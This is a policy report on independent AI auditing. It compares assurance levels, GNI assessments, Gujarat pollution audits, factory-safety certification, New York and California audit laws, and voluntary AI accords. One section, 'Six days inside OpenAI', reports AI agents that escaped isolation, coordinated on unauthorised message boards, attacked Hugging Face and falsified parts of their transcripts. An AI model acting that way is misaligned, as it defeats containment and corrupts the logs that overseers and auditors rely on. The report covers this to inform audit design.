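| AAL-1 | Limited testing with restricted access to the model. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company. | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
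| AAL-3 | Access to a fuller range of systems and internal processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The non-public information could include the model's internal workings, its training, governance records, staff interviews and how the company allocates its computing power. The computing allocation could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned. The auditor would get more of this information at each level.

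A rights group that sees "AAL-1" on a report would know that the auditor took a good deal on trust. It should also check the report's date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, employees of leading AI companies, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor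 Y Combinator. Insurers would benefit from better evidence about AI risk. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so some of the people calling for more audits would also get the work, though these interests don't discredit the levels.

### How the Global Network Initiative checks companies

Technology companies have shown confidential evidence to outsiders for more than a decade through the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Its member companies promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. An outside assessor examines each company every two or three years, following GNI's published toolkit (GNI, 2024).

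**Choosing the assessor.** GNI accredits a pool of assessors, and the company picks one and negotiates the fee. If another member doubts the assessor's independence, GNI's board decides by a simple majority. GNI's *Assessment FAQ* says the assessor may not seek or accept a job with the company for 12 months afterwards.

**Choosing the cases.** An assessment normally covers eight cases, and GNI suggests that four of them concern specific government demands. Members from outside the companies propose cases and discuss them with the company and the assessor, who make the final choice. If they reject a proposal, the assessor must list it in the report and explain why. This rule is worth copying because, although a company can still avoid an awkward case, it can't hide this from the reviewers.

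The company may draft most of the answers and case studies in the assessment report, leaving the assessor to verify them. It can withhold information because a law forbids disclosure, or to protect legal advice, users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position. The assessor must then state whether the remaining information was sufficient. GNI's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of attorney-client privilege had restricted what the first assessors could see. The company also reviews the draft twice and can remove confidential material.

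**Reviewing and voting.** Until the current round, only the board judged the companies. Now a task force drawn from the wider membership makes the first judgement, and the board makes the final decision (Aung, 2025, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*). Task force members can read the reports through a secure portal for three weeks before they meet, but can't download or print them. They spend at least an hour on each company.

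GNI's *Governance Charter* gives the board up to 13 seats: six for companies, three for civil society, two for academics, one for investors and one for an independent chair. A decision on compliance needs votes from two-thirds of the full board (nine members), including at least half of each group, so two of the three civil society members can block a favourable verdict. But placing a company under "special review", a period of closer scrutiny, requires the same majority, so the seven members from outside the companies can't do it without three company votes.

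GNI publishes the board's verdict on each company, along with general lessons and case studies, most of them anonymous. The company can keep any non-public information out. It also writes its own public account. Under the toolkit, this account should avoid words such as "pass" and "compliance".

### No known failures

No company is known to have failed a GNI assessment. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reports that all three founding companies were in compliance. GNI's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments* reports the same of five companies, and GNI (2023) reached a favourable verdict on all 11 in the 2021/22 round. That makes 19 favourable verdicts out of 19, excluding the 11 companies in the 2018/19 round, whose verdicts are unconfirmed, and the current round, whose results GNI has begun to publish.

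Every company passes GNI's assessment, so a pass can't help a user choose between them. The uniform results don't show that GNI is lenient, because its members chose to join and the test is whether a company is "making a good faith effort" and improving over time. A company could pass while still handling some government demands badly. GNI acknowledges that its board can't check thousands of government requests a year, and the 2021/22 round drew on 88 cases and 114 interviews. An AI framework with a similar test should publish something more informative, such as the number of recommendations each company accepted and carried out.

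The digital rights group EFF had deeper objections. It had helped set up GNI in 2008 but resigned in October 2013, before GNI published its first assessments. Documents leaked that year had revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In its resignation letter, EFF (2013) wrote that companies couldn't talk about the secret orders they had received, so it could no longer sign joint statements that relied on what companies said about the security of their products. It also didn't believe that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover weaknesses that governments had secretly created.

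EFF credited GNI with helping to make the companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and said it would keep working with them under its own name. It objected, without accusing the companies of bad faith, that an honest company and an honest assessor could still produce a misleading report. The same could happen in AI if a government ordered a developer to keep quiet about a model's weakness.

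The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2016. Its directors, Labowitz and Posner (2016), wrote in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* that GNI still needed a "credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies. GNI has since published its toolkit and opened its reviews to more members, but the assessors' reports remain confidential.

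### Six days inside OpenAI

AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its account of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a joint report on their outside investigation. The joint report counts as one outside check, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, mentions two independent research firms.

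METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the material. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

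OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. They didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned fixes would help. The dates also excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards since May and the breach of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report is therefore not an assessment of whether OpenAI is safe.

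OpenAI says in its opening summary that its models communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to outside systems. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. This matters for any audit that relies on logs, because the audited system may be able to change them. OpenAI's account drew partly on the investigators' work, so agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent confirmation.

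The investigators also had to question the data they were given. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked in their data for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors can check for gaps in the same way, by taking a random sample from one set of records and looking for it in another.

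Many transcripts lacked small pieces of activity, and the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered other transcripts. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and METR expects that other mistakes remain.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also disclosed that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands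 by its conclusions, but any auditor who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* said AI investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators, guaranteed by law if necessary. METR wants more access for a full investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. It also thinks narrower investigations can give the public basic facts sooner, and the OpenAI visits did that in less than a month.

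### Evaluators who stay

In his September 2026 essay calling for coordination on testing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that these evaluators would have "employee-like access" and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier labs to have embedded evaluators.

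An embedded evaluator could watch a release decision as it happened, or check in November whether the company had made the changes it promised in August. But "employee-like" is vague. Employees may see only their own team's work, and they usually can't publish what they learn.

No known public account describes an evaluator starting work under either pledge. It is also unclear who would choose the evaluators, what they could publish and whether a company could remove them after a bad finding. A group that wants to rely on their work should ask for those terms first. Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment needs channels for reporting failed safety checks to people outside the company. Embedded evaluators especially need such a channel, because it is hard to criticise people you have worked beside for a year.

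### Keeping secrets without hiding failures

Publishing attack methods can be dangerous, and companies also have to protect the private conversations in their records of how people use a model. These reasons for secrecy don't apply to the date of a test, the number of failures or the company's decision to release the model anyway. A framework can use several remedies for the material that does need protection.

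| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers | A few vetted people see material that nobody can publish | Everyone else has to trust their judgement |
| Redacted reports | The public sees the conclusions and some of the evidence | The company may remove what embarrasses it |
| Government institutes as intermediaries | Officials can test for dangers that involve classified knowledge | Governments have interests and secrets of their own |

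Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Civil society members could nominate one of those auditors, so they would at least know whose judgement they were trusting. That wouldn't fully answer EFF's objection, because an auditor who learned of a secret order couldn't tell anyone else about it. But the auditor could have the right to refuse to sign a joint statement without giving a reason, and a refusal would warn the others.

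Brundage and colleagues would give the full text of redacted reports to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public version should include a statement like METR's on whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Better still, the company would label each cut as security, privacy or trade secret, and let someone outside the company settle disputes. OpenAI limited quotations from its agents' reasoning to protect its intellectual property, so readers can't assume that every cut is meant to prevent an attack.

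The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, are the obvious government testers. They can work on weapons risks that a charity couldn't lawfully or safely handle. They can also publish unwelcome findings, such as the UK institute's account, linked in METR's report, of unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber tests. But some of SAFA's planners doubted that CAISI had enough resources. A government that wants to use a model may also not want the model's flaws made public, and in the case that drove EFF out of GNI, the secrecy came from the government.

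Security institutes also have little reason to look for discrimination or harm to workers. A framework could give them the weapons and cyber tests and leave other tests, which need much less secrecy, to independent auditors and rights groups. If a model ranks job applicants by race, publishing the full test results doesn't help an attacker.

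## Choosing and paying the auditors

An auditor with full access may still write a lenient report if the company chose the auditor, pays the bill and can hire someone else next year. Most audits work this way, including the Global Network Initiative's.

This arrangement can go wrong without anyone lying. An auditor who wants to keep a client may accept a weak explanation or skip a test that would take another week. And if companies can choose their auditors, those who interpret the rules most generously will get the most work, even if all of them are sincere.

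### The price of a fail

Suppose an auditor expects $2 million in future fees from an AI company and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of losing the company as a client if it fails the company's audit. Reporting a failure honestly would then cost the auditor $1.2 million on average (60 per cent of $2 million).

A false pass costs the auditor money only if someone discovers it. If the auditor gains $1.2 million from a false pass and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $12 million to make honesty more profitable. A small auditing firm may not have $12 million, and a fine beyond its means won't deter it any more than the largest fine it can pay.

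Raising the chance of discovery to 20 per cent would halve the necessary penalty to $6 million. Letting someone other than the audited company assign the auditor would reduce it further. If the chance of losing the work after a fail drops from 60 per cent to 2 per cent, reporting a fail honestly costs the auditor only $40,000 on average, and at the original 10 per cent chance of discovery a penalty of just over $400,000 is enough.

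This calculation includes only money, but many auditors also care about their reputation or the public. Friendship with a client's staff can make them more lenient, though, so a framework can't rely on good character to keep audits honest.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether a different way of choosing and paying auditors works comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

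Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, although its rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Average prices were too low to cover the cost of the readings, which suggests that auditors often hadn't taken all of them.

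The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones as a control group. The new rules changed four things at once:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
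| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some control plants so the researchers could see how auditors behaved under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of their readings just under the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as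 within the limits.

Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules simultaneously reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't only due to better auditors joining the scheme. However, auditors still reported more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

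Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit. The fall came mainly from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with very high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

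The plants under the new rules got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at these plants just as the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on each other. Their reasoning and Gujarat's experience with rotation suggest how each remedy could fail if an AI framework adopted it alone.

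| Remedy | What it prevents | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | The company shops for a lenient auditor or drops a strict one | The fee is too low to pay for proper tests |
| A common fund pays | The company holds back payment until it likes the report | The company still picks a lenient auditor |
| A fixed fee | Auditors compete on price by skipping tests | The auditor keeps the money and does little work |
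| Repeat checks | False passes go unnoticed | A lenient reputation still attracts clients |
| Rotation | Auditor and company grow too close | The next client also prefers a lenient auditor |

Rotation is probably the easiest of these measures for companies to accept, but auditors in Gujarat falsely passed more than a quarter of readings even with the three-year cap in force. Rotation is also harder in AI than in a textile factory, because a new team may need months to learn a developer's systems. It makes sense as an addition to outside assignment, but it would be a weak substitute.

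Repeat checks transfer well to AI audits where the auditor reports a fact. A second team can send the same job applications to the same model and see whether it gets the same rankings, or recount the safety tests the company ran before a release. The company would have to keep the audited version of the model available, because otherwise a different result could come from a change in the model rather than an error in the first audit.

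Judgements are harder to check than measurements. A chimney's emissions have a true value at a given moment, but two careful auditors can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with a second team would encourage them to guess what that team will say. A framework could instead pay bonuses only for facts that someone can measure again, and publish both opinions when auditors disagree on a judgement.

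Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and most engineers who know how to sample smoke can do it at any factory. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and some of them have worked for the developers or taken money from the developers' employees. Excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave only two or three. Picking one of three at random is still much better than letting the company choose, because the company can't punish an auditor for failing it.

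The hardest part of the Gujarat study to copy is the regulator, which could order a plant to close or cut off its electricity. About a tenth of the plants in the sample had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the study. Plants seem to have cleaned up because they expected truthful reports to reach an agency with that power. A voluntary AI framework has no such agency, so better audits might produce more truthful reports without changing what companies do.

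The body that assigns the auditors must also be independent of the companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards authority, SAFA, that would accredit auditors, and according to current reports the companies would control it. Suppose an auditor expects $2 million in future fees from each of the three founders and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of losing its SAFA accreditation if it fails one of them. Losing accreditation would cost the auditor $6 million, so honestly failing a founder would cost it $1.2 million on average, the same as before.

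A workable version for AI would have companies pay into a fund according to their size, several years in advance. People the companies can't dismiss would run the fund, set the fees and pick the auditor from those without a conflict of interest. Civil society groups could hold some of those posts without being skilled in testing models. The fund would also have to cover computing costs, because giving an auditor free use of a company's models is a form of payment. Small developers would need a discount, or the fund would become one more cost that favours the largest companies.

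### Two factory disasters

On 20 August 2012, the certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under a labour standard called SA8000. The factory burned on 11 September. Nearly 300 workers died, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, which sets the standard. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* gives the number as over 250.

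Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, reported that two inspectors had visited the factory and that the standard they audited against, SA8000, covered nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. But much of such an audit can be done at a desk. Zaheer's *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (2012) describes the certificate as following an audit of a company's "policies, procedures and documentation". An inspector can find a good fire procedure in a file without learning whether workers could get out.

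RINA (2018) defended its work, saying that SA8000 is a voluntary standard that encourages companies to develop a management system, and that the factory complied when RINA's auditors assessed it two months before the fire. If so, conditions must have worsened afterwards. That could explain some hazards, since a manager can lock a door at any time, but it is a less convincing explanation for the deficient fire systems that a later complaint described.

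Survivors, victims' families, unions and campaign groups made that complaint in September 2018 to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints about multinational companies. According to OECD Watch, they alleged that RINA should also have found child labour and forced overtime. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* explains that they asked RINA to publish the audit report and wanted a payment system without the conflict that arises when factory owners pay for audits. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families, and the case ended without a resolution.

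The case shows how little a recent certificate can be worth, but there is no public evidence that RINA's inspectors passed the factory to keep a client. They could have been careless, or the factory could have deceived them. Publishing the audit report would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

Audits failed in a different way at Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories and collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited factories there, but they were social auditors, who check matters such as pay, working hours and child labour. Their clients hadn't hired them to judge whether the building was structurally sound, which takes a structural engineer. The Bangladesh safety accord, set up after the collapse, sent engineers to inspect factories.

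Independent payment might have produced a stricter audit at Ali Enterprises. It would probably have made no difference at Rana Plaza, because an honest social auditor could have checked everything in the contract without assessing the cracks in the building. An AI certificate should therefore also list the important risks that the auditor wasn't hired to examine.

### The health AI laboratories that never opened

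In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tried to build an auditing system for a whole sector. CHAI is a nonprofit with thousands of members, including hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates. At the end of 2023, its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI before hospitals used it. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of about 30 labs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the Biden administration liked the idea, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to do the testing.

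CHAI promoted the laboratories before it had settled who would pay for them. In October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss basic questions, including who the customers were and how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

Critics had already noticed that CHAI's leaders included people from Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and feared that these organisations would control which competitors reached the market. In May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. She and three other Republican members of Congress later asked the health department to withdraw its support, as Fox reported in *Republicans want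 changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. They argued that the laboratories could create conflicts of interest and erode public trust, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism*.

Some of the critics had interests of their own, including the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups. But their worry had a real basis beyond who sat on the board. One start-up told Fierce Healthcare that some companies had agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Nobody has published the terms. If CHAI earns more when a company it has vetted sells more, it has a reason to keep that company on its list.

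The plan failed early in 2025. Anderson said hospitals turned out to be more interested in help monitoring the AI they already used than in having new AI tested before they bought it. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. If that was typical, hospitals were unlikely to pay for a network of laboratories as well, and nobody else had agreed to pay for one.

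CHAI didn't announce the change until June, and Anderson told members that month that the laboratories were "not dead". He later called the idea a misstep. That autumn, Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* still reported that CHAI had two certified laboratories, so the public record is unclear about what existed. CHAI had backed one project that resembled a laboratory, in which a company tested heart-failure software on data from two medical schools.

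The health department under President Trump openly turned against CHAI in October 2025. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, deputy secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories and accused CHAI of acting as a regulator. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI. The plan for the laboratories had already collapsed months before the article, perhaps partly because of pressure from Republicans in Congress.

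CHAI now mostly writes guidance. In May 2026, it released playbooks to help hospitals prepare for a voluntary certification from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). In August, it announced a working group on cybersecurity (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). The American Heart Association is building a smaller laboratory for heart-related AI with a private partner, so the laboratory idea may survive in a narrower form.

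Most of the inside account comes from Fierce Healthcare, which relied partly on anonymous executives and disclosed that its reporter had taken a job at a health AI company during the work. CHAI members raised the unanswered question about payment at a meeting that journalists attended, so that part of the account doesn't depend on the anonymous executives.

### Hiring audits in New York

New York City has required independent audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or promote staff must get a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

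For the central measure, an auditor divides the rate at which a hiring tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a warning of possible discrimination. A second auditor with the same data could easily repeat this calculation, so hiring tools are good candidates for Gujarat's repeat checks.

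A more basic problem in New York is finding the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (under 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no report has broken the law, because some employers don't use such tools and others may have decided that their tool falls outside the law's definition.

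Gujarat had a similar problem. In each year of the experiment, around 30 per cent of the plants in the sample filed no audit report, usually claiming that the rule didn't apply to them. The new rules for auditors made no clear difference to this. Even a framework that chooses its auditors well therefore needs a public list of who must have an audit, so that anyone can see when a report is missing.

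The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to AI Audits USA. These were not proven, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. The city has promised to improve, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

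The Comptroller's review in effect rechecked the regulator's work. City officials had no clients to lose, so their poor results also suggest that removing the financial conflict isn't enough when reviewers lack the skill, time or instructions to check properly.

### California's auditor registry

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors, alongside SB 813, which deals with independent verification organisations, CIO Dive reports. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California must first join a public register.

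The statute (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a large developer follows its own published safety framework would probably count, because California law requires those developers to comply with their frameworks. An audit against a consortium's voluntary criteria, such as Appia's, probably wouldn't count.

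The statute's independence rules cover several familiar conflicts:

| Conflict | Rule in AB 1405 |
|---|---|
| The auditor has a stake in the company | No audit if the interest would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| The company pays for the audit | Allowed, because reasonable pay isn't by itself a prohibited interest |
| The auditor helped build the system | The auditor can't evaluate its own work |
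| A member of the audit team used to work for the company | A 12-month wait if the person had a material role in what the audit covers |
| A member of the audit team wants a job there | No seeking or accepting one during the audit |

The last rule was stronger in earlier drafts, which barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, as the Global Network Initiative does. The final text allows an auditor to apply to the company days after finishing the report. This is a significant gap, because a job offer can be worth more to an individual than any audit fee.

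The law also lets the company choose its auditor and negotiate the price. It doesn't provide for a common fund, rotation of auditors or routine repeat checks. In the earlier calculation, an auditor would still lose $1.2 million by being honest. But the law makes misconduct riskier, because anyone can report it to the state, auditors can't retaliate against employees who do, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. A firm that depends on covered audits for its income could lose more from removal than from a fine.

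Licensed accountants can instead meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and their licensing board would investigate complaints against them. Those standards are well established, although accountants also normally take their fees from the companies they audit.

Outsiders may never see the results of a California audit. The auditor's report must describe the scope, the findings and any important gaps in access, but AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give it to anyone except the company. A rights group that wants to read it would need another law requiring disclosure, or a framework whose members agree to publish their reports.

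The state agency that will run the register can adopt further professional standards on independence. A rights group could ask it to restore the 12-month job ban and require rotation. The agency may not be able to assign auditors or set up a common fund without new legislation, but a consortium could do both by contract before the register opens.

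## Giving the findings consequences

Even a well-paid, independent auditor can report that a company skipped a safety test and see nothing happen. The company's duty to act on the finding can come from a public pledge, a contract or a statute, and each gives different people the power to demand action.

| | Pledge | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke it | Anyone can complain, but nobody has a right to an answer | The parties that signed | Whoever the law names, usually a public official and sometimes an injured person |
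| Before whom | The press, customers, shareholders or a government | An arbitrator or a court | A regulator or a court |
| What the company can lose | Reputation and goodwill | Money, or the freedom to ignore its promise | Fines, damages or permission to sell |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is supposed to set up four layers of control: monitoring of its own models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

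Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves, which is close to the job planned for SAFA.

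CNA (2026) reports that the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, so a company that missed this target would not have broken a commitment. The order of the dates is awkward too, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check.

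Civil society has no part in the accord. Only the president and company executives signed it. Each company's auditors report to its board and have no stated duty to publish anything. A company could hire a nonprofit as its evaluator, but the nonprofit would then be a contractor with only the rights its contract gave it.

The companies do have reasons to take the accord seriously. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Earlier in the year, the same administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order. But a rights group can't apply that kind of pressure, and the government can withdraw it or use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

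### The Paris call

Civil society was a little more involved in Paris. The meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November had about 50 participants, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). They included eight heads of state or government, the US Treasury secretary, managers from seven companies, researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, and representatives of civil society.

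The signatory developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, build in ways to shut the models down and let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders.

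The repository could be useful to outsiders because they would see when a result is missing. If three developers post their tests for a dangerous ability and a fourth posts nothing, a journalist or a customer can ask why. But Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks means of enforcement. Civil society representatives attended the meeting, but no reported commitment gives them a role in running the repository or judging whether a company has kept its word.

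Outsiders can sometimes help make a voluntary pledge legally enforceable. California already requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that copies its Paris promises into its framework takes on a legal duty to keep them. Under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers, which may include advertising a safety practice that doesn't exist. A rights group can ask the commission to investigate but can't bring its own suit under that law. Groups invited to the next summit might do better to ask for these steps than for more supportive wording in the declaration.

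### The Bangladesh Accord

Unions gained a much stronger position in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed a five-year contract called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Bangladeshi unions also signed, but campaign groups such as Clean Clothes Campaign signed only as witnesses, so they could speak up but couldn't enforce the contract.

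The unions and the brands each chose up to three members of the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. It had agreed not to interfere with the inspections unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

Each finding then set off a series of duties:

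1. Engineers inspected a factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and the factory got a repair plan with deadlines.
2. The Accord published the inspection report and the plan, normally within weeks, so workers and journalists could see which repairs were late.
3. The brands had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better prices.
4. If a factory refused to make them, the brands had to stop buying from it.
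5. If a brand failed to do its part, a union could take it to the steering committee and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

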